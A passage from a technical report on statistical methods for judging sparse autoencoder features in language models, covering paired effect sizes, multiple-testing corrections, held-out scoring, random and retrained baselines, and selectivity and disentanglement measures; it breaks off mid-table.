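Pooled *d* is the relevant measure for someone who wants to use the feature as a monitor. A monitor receives one text without its partner, and an activation of 6 is weak evidence of gender when masculine texts range from 1 to 10. Minimal pairs are meant to test whether changing the gender reliably changes the activation, and $d_z$ is the better measure for that.

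But $d_z$ doesn't measure the size of the change itself. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* describes it as a signal-to-noise measure, the average change relative to how much the change varies. A feature that rises by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002 across the changes, has a $d_z$ of 5 even if its activation normally reaches 50. It is therefore worth reporting the raw mean difference alongside both effect sizes, as *Is "sky" bluer than "grass" is green?* does in a comparison of psychology experiments.

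Psychologists have long had trouble with effect sizes for paired measurements, which depend on the spread used to calculate them. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* gives made-up reaction times for ten people, who are on average 17 milliseconds faster in one condition. Dividing this average difference by the spread of the individual differences gives an effect size of 0.96, but dividing it by the average spread of the two conditions gives 0.31.

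Papers use both versions, so comparing effect sizes across them is risky. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) uses pooled *d* for SAE features on unpaired texts, such as positive and negative film reviews. *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters* (Zhao, 2026) uses the paired version on invented words that differ in one letter, such as "brev" and "brov". Language models had rated these words for size, brightness and other qualities.

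Two other measures don't divide by a spread. The first is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), also used in the tests of true and false sentences. It is the chance that a random feminine text scores above a random masculine one, counting ties as half. In the example, the feminine text scores higher in 14 of the 25 possible combinations and ties in 2, so the AUC is 15/25 = 0.60. Like pooled *d*, the AUC ignores the pairing. The second measure counts the pairs in which the feminine text scores higher, which here is four of the five, with one tie.

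An even simpler measure is the difference in firing rates, which is the percentage of feminine texts on which the feature fires at all minus the percentage of masculine texts on which it does. In the example the difference is zero, because the feature fires on all ten texts. The measure is much more informative for most SAE features, which are usually off.

### Features that are usually silent

SAE activations can be sparse. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, 85 statements that were coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined (posing an open conceptual question). Of the 16,384 features in the SAE, an average of 10.9 were active at the last token of each prompt. Even if every activation came from a different feature, only about 927 features (85 × 10.9) could have fired, so at least 94% never fired at that position.

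A feature that never activates during the test has no effect size, because its average response and its spread are both zero, and 0/0 is undefined. Software may report the effect size as zero, but that isn't evidence that the feature ignores the dimension. The feature may respond to gender only in medical texts, for example, and the test may not have included any.

For features that fire occasionally, $d_z$ has an odd property. Suppose a feature responds by $c$ in a fraction $q$ of the pairs and by 0 in the rest. The mean response is $qc$ and the standard deviation of the responses is $c\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so in a large sample

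$$d_z = \frac{qc}{c\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

The strength $c$ cancels. The effect size depends only on how often the feature responds:

| Share of pairs with a response | $d_z$ |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 9% | 0.31 |
| 39% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 3.00 |

A perfect detector of the word "princess" would have a tiny effect size in a test where only 1% of the pairs contain that word. An average response of 1 could come from a feature that responds with 1 in every pair or from one that responds with 100 in a single pair out of a hundred, and we would describe those features very differently. The ROC area doesn't help much either. If a feature fires on 9% of feminine texts and never on masculine ones, 91% of comparisons are ties between two zeros, and the area is 0.545, close to chance.

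It is better to report how often the feature fires on each version, and how strongly it fires when it does. Here the rates are 9% and 0%, so the feature misses most feminine texts but never fires on masculine ones. (The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency build on similar counts.) In a paired test, the researcher can also count the pairs in which the feature fires on only one text. If it fires only on the feminine text in 12 pairs and only on the masculine one in 2, a coin flip for each of the 14 pairs would give a split at least that uneven about 1.3% of the time. For a 3 to 0 split, that probability is 25%, however strong the three activations are.

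Rank tests reduce the influence of outliers by replacing each value with its position in the sorted list, so a response of 100 counts only as the largest value. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test does this for the differences within pairs, and the Mann–Whitney test does it for two unpaired groups. For each layer and each direction of a contrast, Zhou and colleagues kept the 50 features with the largest effect size *d* among those that passed a Mann–Whitney test.

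The estimated stability of a mean response also depends on which observations are treated as independent. Suppose a test has ten templates with 20 pairs each, and a feature responds by 5 in every pair from two of the templates and by 0 in all the others. The mean response is 1. A researcher can estimate how stable this mean is with the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and recomputes the mean. After thousands of repetitions, the researcher takes the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. Drawing individual pairs gives a range of about 0.7 to 1.3, which suggests the mean is stable. Drawing whole templates gives a range of 0 to 2.5, which reaches 0 because about one resample in nine includes neither of the responsive templates.

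The wider range is the right one to report if the claim is about gender in general rather than these ten templates. Seshadri and colleagues reworded templates and showed that results can depend heavily on the wording. Lee makes the same point about the 85 statements. They are five versions each of 17 cases, so confidence intervals that treat them as 85 separate observations are too narrow.

### Testing thousands of features at once

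A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the feature does not respond to the dimension. For the five pairs above, multiplying $d_z$ by $\sqrt{5}$ gives a *t*-statistic of 3.16, which corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.03. A *t*-test that ignores the pairing gives a *p*-value of about 0.65.

Neither figure means much if the feature is one of thousands tested. Testing an SAE's 16,384 features on four dimensions takes 65,536 comparisons. If no feature responded to anything, about 655 of those comparisons would still have *p* below 0.01. If a researcher found 1,000 such results, up to about two-thirds of them could be due to chance.

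The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, each *p*-value has to be below 0.05/65,536, or about 0.00000076. In a test based on shuffled labels, a small set of pairs may not be able to produce a *p*-value this low.

Shuffling means swapping the labels "feminine" and "masculine" within pairs. If gender makes no difference to the feature, every combination of swaps is equally likely. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations. In the example, four of them give an average difference at least as far from zero as the real one (pair 5 is a tie, so swapping its labels changes nothing), so the *p*-value is 4/32 = 0.125. The *t*-test gave 0.03 because it assumes the differences follow a bell curve, which can't be confirmed from five pairs. Even with no tie, the smallest possible *p*-value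 from five pairs is 2/32 = 0.06. Passing the Bonferroni threshold above takes at least 22 pairs, and the feature has to respond in the same direction in all of them.

With more pairs, there are too many combinations to list, so the researcher draws some at random. Lee did this for a probe that separated coherent from incoherent statements, shuffling the labels 1,999 times within each case's five versions. The *p*-value was 0.0005 (1 in 2,000), the lowest that 1,999 shuffles can give. Multiplying by the 35 layers tested gives 0.0175, still below 0.05. For 65,536 tests, 1,999 shuffles would be too few, since the same correction would need more than a million. A method that needs fewer shuffles is to swap the labels for all features at once and record only the largest effect in the SAE each time. Each feature's actual effect is then compared with these largest chance effects. Swapping all features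 together also preserves the correlations between them, which the Bonferroni correction does not account for.

When the aim is to draw up a list of candidates, it may be acceptable for a few to be wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It sorts the $m$ *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

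$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $k$ is the position in the list and $q$ is the tolerated share. Everything up to that point passes. Suppose that $q$ is 0.1 and 1,000 of the 65,536 results pass. The cut-off is then about 0.0015, and roughly 100 results would fall below it by luck, which is a tenth of the 1,000. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, use this procedure to choose features for each of their tasks.

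Features that never fire can't pass any test, and leaving them out reduces the number of tests to correct for. This is legitimate as long as the researcher uses only the overall firing rate to decide which features to leave out. If the researcher left out features because they fire equally often on both versions, the correction would cover too few tests, since those features have in effect already been tested.

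*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a different method that also handles correlated features. It tested the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. It paired each feature with a "knockoff", an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the label. A classifier then received the features and their copies together, and a feature passed if the classifier gave it clearly more weight than its copy. The threshold was meant to keep the expected share of false discoveries at 10%. Of the 512 features, 129 passed.

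The 10% guarantee requires knowing the distribution of the activations accurately. Enkhbayar approximates it with a bell curve, which fits poorly because most activations are zero. The paper describes the other 75% of features as noise or spurious correlation, but a feature can fail such a test because its signal is weak or because a similar feature received the weight instead.

### Choosing features on one set of pairs and scoring them on another

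Correcting the *p*-values does not correct the effect sizes. If none of 16,384 features responds to gender, and their responses to 20 pairs are independent and normally distributed, the largest $d_z$ will still be about 1.1 by chance, which counts as large. On 20 new pairs, that feature's expected $d_z$ is zero. Top-ranked features that do respond to gender have a milder form of the same problem, because they rank high partly by luck.

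*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes the error of circular analysis, or "double dipping", as using the same data to select something and then to measure it. Even careful studies can make this error. Enkhbayar reports that the 129 selected features differ from the rejected ones by a Cohen's *d* of 1.79 on the knockoff score, and takes this as validation. But the method selected those features for their high scores. Comparing the top quarter of random, normally distributed numbers with the rest would give a *d* of about 2.7.

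Lee's analysis of SAE features is a good example because Lee openly acknowledges the problem. For each of the four kinds of statement, Lee looked for features that fired on at least 5% of its prompts and were most active, on average, for that kind. Lee then charted the two that stood out most, using the same 85 prompts. Only 12 prompts were underdetermined and 17 were coherent, so a feature could meet the 5% rule for either kind by firing on a single prompt.

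The most striking candidate was feature 753, which fired on 9% of the paradoxes (three of 32) and on no other prompts. If a feature fired on three of the 85 prompts at random, all three would be paradoxes about 5% of the time, so a search through hundreds of features should turn up some like this by chance. The rewordings make such a result even more likely, because three versions of one paradox share much of their vocabulary. Lee calls the features candidates, reports no *p*-values and recommends testing them on a much larger independent set.

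The remedy is to split the pairs into two sets before looking at any of them. Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts and made all their measurements on another 1,755. For minimal pairs, all pairs from the same template should go in the same set, as they did in the study of singular and plural subjects. Lee likewise kept all five versions of each case together for the probe, so that no case appeared in both the training and test sets.

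Dividing the data also shows how repeatable the effect sizes are. Zhao randomly split the word pairs for each letter contrast into two halves, computed the effect sizes in each half and correlated them. Adjusted for the smaller size of the halves, the correlations ranged from 0.79 for temperature to 0.92 for weight. One could do the same for features by computing every $d_z$ separately on each half of the templates and comparing the results.

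Held-out scoring corrects for lucky selection, but the selected cases are still not typical. Zhao compared the models' ratings with people's judgments, such as which of two invented words sounded bigger. People agreed with the models 85.3% of the time on word pairs chosen for strong and consistent effects, and 65.7% across all letter contrasts. Both tests used new participants, so the higher figure reflects real agreement, but only on the selected pairs. Similarly, a high average among the 50 best gender features is weak evidence of how the SAE as a whole represents gender.

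### Comparing with random features

A response can be statistically reliable without showing that the SAE has learned anything. The model's activations on "She was pleased" and "He was pleased" differ in some direction, and a randomly drawn direction is almost never exactly perpendicular to it. A random direction will therefore respond slightly to the difference in every pair. Because $d_z$ measures consistency rather than size, even a weak response can have a high $d_z$. A researcher can measure how high by running the same pairs through randomly drawn features.

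Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with some parts kept at or near their random starting values. They froze the feature directions in one version and the encoder weights in another, and in a third they let the directions move only a limited distance. These SAEs did nearly as well as normal ones on common tests. They scored 0.87 compared with 0.90 on how accurately text descriptions matched the features' activations, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 on how well individual features picked out concepts such as sentiment.

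The result is less damning than it sounds, at least for the SAEs whose directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. That is a big change in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction that starts perpendicular to a concept can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, where 1 means the same direction. So these features were not random by the end of training. Still, a test that gives almost the same score to a normal SAE and a partly random one is weak evidence for either.

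Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the more realistic setting, where some features were much more common than others, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs mostly recovered the common features, so a rare concept in a minimal-pair test may have no SAE feature of its own, and the highest-scoring feature may represent something else that partly overlaps with the concept.

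Another baseline randomises the language model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained SAEs on models with random weights, which have learned nothing about language, and found that descriptions of the SAE features could score surprisingly close to those for a trained model. An untrained model still represents "she" and "he" with different vectors, so some of its features should respond to a gender edit, especially at the edited word. If they respond as strongly as the trained model's features, the trained model's response may only show that the two words are different.

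### Training the SAE again

Training an SAE starts from random weights, and a different start can lead to different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random start, and matched each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction both gave the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared, compared with 42% for a smaller SAE on Pythia-160M.

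The figure depends heavily on the set-up. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty, like the one described at the start of this report, than in TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number $k$ of features active per token. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M for each of three values of $k$. The share of features that recurred in all three runs fell from 64% at $k = 64$ to 56% at $k = 128$ and 3% at $k = 256$.

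The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million for one SAE design. But the small-sample SAEs came close to the 500-million-token SAE in reconstructing the model's activations and in picking out concepts with a single feature. An SAE can therefore do well on standard tests even if few of its features would reappear in a longer training run.

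Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated the probability that each feature reappears in another run. The average was about 75%, but few features were close to it. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, partly because the model was smaller and the matching rule was looser, since it compared only the decoder directions and let several features share a counterpart.

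The features that failed to return also fired less often than the stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, and were more likely to respond to spelling rather than meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% of those for stable features. A gender feature that fires on the letters "she" wherever they occur would fit this pattern.

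However, a feature that does not reappear in another run is not necessarily an accident. Paulo and Belrose found that many unshared features had clear descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features together covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, but each SAE divided that region differently. One run might have a single feature for female people, while another has one for female pronouns and one for nouns such as "queen" and "aunt". In that case, the model's response to gender is repeatable even though the individual feature is not, so it makes more sense to measure the group's combined response.

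The direct check is to run the same pairs on several retrained SAEs, select the best gender feature in each using half of the templates, and compare their scores on the other half. This may take too much compute for large models, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which features would recur. Their classifier used six simple statistics, such as how often a feature fires and how strongly, and reached an ROC area of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lies to those of its ten nearest neighbours. Crowded features were more stable, the opposite of what they had expected. A classifier fitted on Pythia-70M also worked on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance (0.414), but rescaling the statistics to suit that model raised the ROC area to 0.772.

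## How do you tell whether a feature responds to one dimension and not to others?

A feature's response to gender may be large and hold up on new pairs, while the same feature responds just as strongly to tense. The label "female" would then be wrong, or at least incomplete. To check for this, a researcher tests the feature on minimal pairs for several dimensions and collects the results in a response table, which has a row for each feature, a column for each dimension and an effect size in each cell. A small invented example:

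| | Gender | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A feature's row shows its selectivity, and a dimension's column shows its independence, which is how far the dimension is tied to its own feature and not to the features of other dimensions. Feature 1 is selective because it responds only to gender. Feature 2, the tense feature, is not selective because it responds to both tense and gender. Gender is therefore not independent, but tense is, because only Feature 2 responds to it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction for steering, where the cells hold the effects of changing a feature.

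Feature 1 can serve as a gender detector, since it responds to nothing else in the table. But Feature 2 also carries gender, so finding every feature that does requires reading the whole column.

A real table has thousands of rows, most of them close to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) compared how often each feature of a speech model fires on the same texts in an emotional and a neutral voice. For anger, happiness and sadness, most features fired about equally often in both, and a small group fired much more often in the emotional voice. The paper calls this difference a selectivity score, but this report would call it a response, because it compares one emotion with neutral speech. The word "selectivity" has another meaning in research on probes. Doshi, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Delta Selectivity*, defines it as a probe's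 accuracy minus that of a second probe trained on randomised labels.

The cells in a row also need a common unit. The paired effect size $d_z$ does not provide one, because it measures how consistent a response is and not how large, so a tiny but steady response to tense could score higher than a large but variable response to gender. One solution is to divide every cell in the row by the same number, such as the standard deviation of the feature's responses to control pairs. An effect size of 1 then means a response as large as the feature's ordinary background variation. (If the feature is silent on every control pair, that standard deviation is zero and the researcher has to compare raw responses.)

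### Scoring a row

The table gives the absolute values of the effect sizes for two more invented features, in that common unit. It omits the sign because the sign only shows which version of the text activates the feature more.

| | Gender | Sentiment | Tense | Certainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Feature B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

Effects of about this size occur. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text had an average Cohen's *d* of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

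The simplest score is the top share, the fraction of a feature's total response that falls on its strongest dimension. It is 1.6/2.0 = 0.80 for A and 0.9/2.0 = 0.45 for B. With four dimensions the lowest possible value is 0.25, so B is only 0.20 above the minimum. The top share also doesn't depend on the size of the response, so a feature with effects of 0.02, 0, 0 and 0 scores 1. It therefore makes sense to score only features whose strongest response is reliably above the background.

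Another option is the gap between the strongest and second-strongest response, which is 1.4 for A and 0.2 for B. B's small gap shows that two dimensions are plausible labels for it. But the gap grows with the overall strength of the feature. A feature with effects of 8 and 6 has a gap of 2, larger than A's, though it is far less selective.

The class-selectivity index comes from neuroscience. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, applied it to image classifiers:

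$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation on all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit is equally active for every class and 1 if it is active for only one. Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score. Using effect sizes instead of mean activations gives (1.6 − 0.13)/(1.6 + 0.13) = 0.85 for A and 0.42 for B. For a fixed set of dimensions, the index ranks features in the same order as the top share.

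The index becomes hard to interpret when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, a score of 0.9 means that the top class activates the unit 19 times as strongly as the average of the others, but the top class still accounts for less than 2% of the summed class means (19 / (19 + 999)).

Different measures of selectivity can give very different results for the same units. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined 2,239 units in one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier with 1,000 classes. On the class-selectivity index, 1,487 units scored above 0.9. Only 14 scored above 0.9 on another common measure, the share of a unit's 60 most activating images that belong to a single class.

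One unit in another layer did well on both measures but was still a poor detector. It scored 0.92 on the index, and 59 of its top 60 images were of monarch butterflies, but 72 of the 1,241 butterfly images did not activate it at all. When Gale and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated butterflies from other images, over 99% of the images above it showed something else. Part of the reason is that only about one image in 580 showed a butterfly, so even a low rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than hits. Minimal pairs would hide this problem because they contain equal numbers of both versions. This matters to anyone who wants to use the feature to monitor ordinary text.

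### Disentanglement and completeness

The top share takes no account of how the rest of the response is distributed. A feature with effects of 1, 1, 0 and 0 has a top share of 0.5, as does one with 1, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.33, though the former responds to two dimensions and the latter to four. Entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread, distinguishes them. Write $p_k$ for the share of a feature's total response that falls on dimension $k$, and $K$ for the number of dimensions. The score is one minus the normalised entropy of the shares:

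$$D = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k}{\ln K}$$

The score is 1 minus the ratio of the entropy of a feature's response shares to the maximum possible entropy. It is 1 if the whole response falls on one dimension and 0 if the response is equal on all of them. Feature A's shares are 0.80, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, which give an entropy of 0.708. Dividing by the maximum for four dimensions, ln 4 = 1.386, gives 0.51, so A scores 0.49. Feature B scores 0.14. The two features with a top share of 0.5 score 0.50 and 0.10.

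| Score | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Top share | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Gap | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Class-selectivity index | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| One minus normalised entropy | 0.49 | 0.14 |

A score of 0.49 seems low for a feature with only one substantial response. The score would be 1 if the three small cells were zero, and they may well be noise. Even if a feature does not respond to a dimension at all, its average response over 50 pairs will differ from zero by about 0.11 in these units, and taking absolute values makes every such error positive. Adding dimensions makes the problem worse. A feature with a gender effect of 1.6 and noise of 0.1 in every other cell scores 0.56 with four dimensions but only 0.24 with twenty.

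Using more pairs reduces the noise. Squaring the effect sizes before computing the shares reduces the noise's influence and raises A's score to 0.91 and B's to 0.36. Neither version of the score is the correct one, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers computed them the same way.

The entropy formula comes from the DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) framework, which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) explains and extends the framework. Using effect sizes in the formula, as above, adapts the original method, which trains a predictor to recover every dimension from all the features together. The original method fills the table with importance weights, which measure how much each feature contributes to each prediction. Disentanglement is calculated by applying the entropy formula to each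 feature's row of weights, then averaging over the features, with more weight on those that matter more for the predictions. Informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are.

Completeness applies the same idea to a column. If $q_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total importance for one dimension, and $L$ is the number of features, then

$$C = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{L} q_i \ln q_i}{\ln L}$$

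Completeness is 1 if only one feature contributes to predicting the dimension and 0 if every feature contributes equally. Eastwood and colleagues report disentanglement and completeness separately because they measure different things. For instance, Mueller and colleagues found high disentanglement but low completeness in SAEs for two language models.

Completeness is stricter than independence. If ten features respond only to gender, gender is still independent, but its completeness is lower. The size of the drop depends on the width of the SAE. Ten equally important features give a completeness of 0 in an SAE with ten features and 0.76 in one with 16,384.

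A feature can also have a large effect size but a low importance weight. If two features respond identically to gender, a predictor may use only one and give the other a weight of zero, which makes it look as if only one feature responds to gender. The response table shows both because it measures each feature separately, but it cannot show whether a feature adds anything to what the others already provide.

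A wide SAE can get a high disentanglement score without separating the dimensions. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the score on artificial representations in which every unit was a mixture of all the dimensions. The score was about 0.42 with 1.5 units per dimension and about 0.80 with ten, although the units were still mixtures. An SAE with 16,384 features tested on four dimensions has 4,096 features per dimension, far more than in that experiment, so it is worth computing the score for random features too, as with single effect sizes.

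### Comparing columns: overlap and correlation

A quick check on independence is to list the features that respond most strongly to each of two dimensions and see how many are on both lists. The Jaccard overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$J = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{|S_1 \cup S_2|}$$

If the top 50 features for sentiment and the top 50 for certainty have 10 in common, the overlap is 10/90 = 0.11. A low overlap is only weak evidence that two dimensions have separate features if the lists are too long. For example, if only five features respond to tense, a list of 50 is mostly noise.

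In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) extended this measure to more than two lists. They listed the 80 units with the highest mean activation for each of four parts of speech, then divided the number of units on all four lists by the number on at least one. The overlap was about 38% for a language model's neurons, 18% for an SAE with about 16,000 features, and lower still for a wider SAE.

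Ranking by mean activation probably inflates these figures, because a feature that is strongly active on nearly all text will be on every list even if it doesn't distinguish parts of speech. Ranking by response to minimal pairs avoids this, because subtracting one activation in a pair from the other cancels constant activity.

Fereidouni and colleagues object to overlap on different grounds, since a feature on several lists may activate at a different level for each concept. They therefore also compare the full distributions of activations, using a score that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. On news articles in four categories, the average score was 0.37 for neurons and 0.65 for features of the narrower SAE. But a feature can score high without being selective. One that always activates at 1 for sport, 2 for business, 3 for science and 4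 for world news would score 1 while responding to all four. The score is also set to 1 whenever all of a feature's activations come from one concept, even if the feature fires on only one text. SAE features fire rarely, so this rule may account for part of their advantage.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) summarises the whole table. It pairs each dimension with the feature whose activation correlates best with it, then averages the strengths of those correlations:

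$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl|\rho(f_{\pi(k)}, z_k)\bigr|$$

Here $z_k$ is the label for dimension $k$ (for example, 1 for feminine and 0 for masculine), $f_{\pi(k)}$ is the activation of the feature paired with that dimension, and $\rho$ is the correlation. Usually, each feature can be paired with at most one dimension. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) notes that researchers without labels can use MCC to compare two training runs by pairing the features of one with those of the other.

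A high MCC means each dimension has a feature that tracks it well, but those features may also respond to other dimensions. Suppose feature A's correlation with gender is 0.6 and feature B's correlation with sentiment is 0.4. The MCC over those two dimensions is 0.5, whether or not B also responds to certainty.

Searching through many features also produces high correlations by chance. Joshi and colleagues generated random numbers with half as many units as samples, and got an MCC of 0.83 from pure noise. They recommend at least ten times as many samples as units, and estimate the chance level for $m$ units and $n$ samples as roughly

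$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}$$

Their representations had at most 200 units, and the recommended ratio seems too strict for SAEs. It would require more than 160,000 texts for 16,384 features, but the formula gives a chance level of about 0.14 with only 1,000 texts. The chance level rises to about 0.44 with 100 texts. Mueller and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the features on one set of sentences and computing the correlations on another.

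Correlated dimensions are a separate problem. If most feminine sentences in a test are also positive, a sentiment feature will correlate with gender too. Joshi and colleagues found that as the dimensions became more correlated, the MCC of a thoroughly mixed representation rose towards 1, even though its disentanglement score was close to zero. A crossed design prevents this problem by keeping the labels uncorrelated.

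### Showing that a response is absent

To call feature A selective, a researcher has to show that it responds to gender and that it responds little or not at all to the other dimensions. Running a significance test on each cell and treating the non-significant ones as zero does not show the second part. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that a non-significant result is not evidence that there is no difference. The effect may be real and the test too small to detect it.

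Suppose the test has ten pairs per dimension, and the responses vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1. Feature B's sentiment response of 0.9 is significant (*p* ≈ 0.02), but its certainty response of 0.7 just misses the usual threshold (*p* ≈ 0.054). If we count only significant responses, we would conclude that B is a pure sentiment feature. Smaller tests miss more real responses, so they make more features look selective.

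Equivalence testing requires evidence for the claim that a feature does not respond to a dimension. No test can show that a response is exactly zero, but a test can show that it is too small to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a procedure in which the researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest response worth caring about. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a response beyond the margin in either direction. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the negative and positive margins.

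With a margin of 0.3 and the same standard deviation of 1, the results for feature A would be as follows:

| Dimension | Response | Pairs | 90% interval | Negligible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.1 | 50 | −0.14 to 0.34 | not shown |
| Sentiment | 0.1 | 200 | −0.02 to 0.22 | yes |
| Certainty | 0.2 | 200 | 0.08 to 0.32 | not shown |
| Certainty | 0.2 | 400 | 0.12 to 0.28 | yes |

The response in the last row is both significantly different from zero and negligible. A does respond to certainty, but too weakly to matter by the chosen standard.

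The researcher has to fix the margin before seeing the data, since a wide enough margin would make almost any response count as negligible. In medicine, patients can help to set it. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, where patients report feeling slightly better when their pain differs by 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. Features have no such outside standard. A reasonable choice is a fixed fraction of the main response, such as a fifth, which would be 0.32 for A. If the feature is meant to be used as a monitor, the margin could be the largest change that would not trigger a false alarm.

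The pairs also have to make the feature fire, because a feature that doesn't fire on any of them would pass any equivalence test. If feature A fires only on texts about women, the tense pairs should include "She is pleased" / "She was pleased" rather than "He is pleased" / "He was pleased".

### Dimensions that nobody tested

All these scores depend on which dimensions are in the table. If someone adds formality to the four dimensions and feature A responds to it with an effect of 1.5, A's top share falls from 0.80 to 0.46. A may have been a feature for formal ways of addressing women, such as "Madam", all along, but the original table could not have shown this because it did not include formality.

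The scores also change when the new dimension is irrelevant. If A's response to a fifth dimension is zero, its entropy score rises from 0.49 to 0.56 and its class-selectivity index from 0.85 to 0.88, although the feature itself has not changed. Testing on dimensions a feature is unlikely to respond to can therefore make any feature look more selective. Adding a near-duplicate dimension makes a feature look less selective. If gender in pronouns and gender in nouns have separate columns and A responds equally to both, its top share drops to 0.44.

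The other dimensions tested should therefore be the most plausible alternatives to the feature's label. The texts that activate the feature most are a good place to find them. If those texts are mostly about nurses, the table should include occupation, and if they are mostly letters, it should include formality. A careful report then lists the dimensions compared, as in "selective for gender among gender, sentiment, tense and certainty".

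Some measures don't use labels, which avoids having to choose dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a feature by how similar the images that activate it are to one another, giving more weight to strong activations. This requires another model to measure similarity, and *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) argues that the scores can vary a lot depending on the model used. It proposes a measure that needs neither labels nor a second model at test time. Measures of this kind can find features whose activating inputs have nothing in common, but they can't determine what a coherent feature stands for. If a feature activates on texts about female nurses, for example, the similarity of those texts doesn't show whether the feature responds to gender, occupation or both.

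### When low selectivity is not a fault

An SAE can split a concept among several features, as when one training run produces separate features for female pronouns and female nouns. Each of these responds to gender and not to other dimensions, but gender has more than one such feature. Mueller and colleagues found that a classifier needed at least ten SAE features per concept before adding more made little difference, even for concepts as simple as tense and sentiment.

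Splitting a dimension across several features lowers completeness and can also lower the MCC. In one of Joshi and colleagues' tests, the MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 as they spread each dimension over more units, even though the units together still determined the dimension completely. When a dimension is split this way, the label "female" is too broad for any one feature, and the researcher can either narrow the label to "female pronoun" or measure the response of the whole group.

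The harder case is a feature like B, which responds to both sentiment and certainty. It might combine two unrelated responses, or it might stand for a single concept that involves both, such as confident praise. The response table can't tell these apart, as two invented sets of activations show:

| | certainly pleased | possibly pleased | certainly upset | possibly upset |
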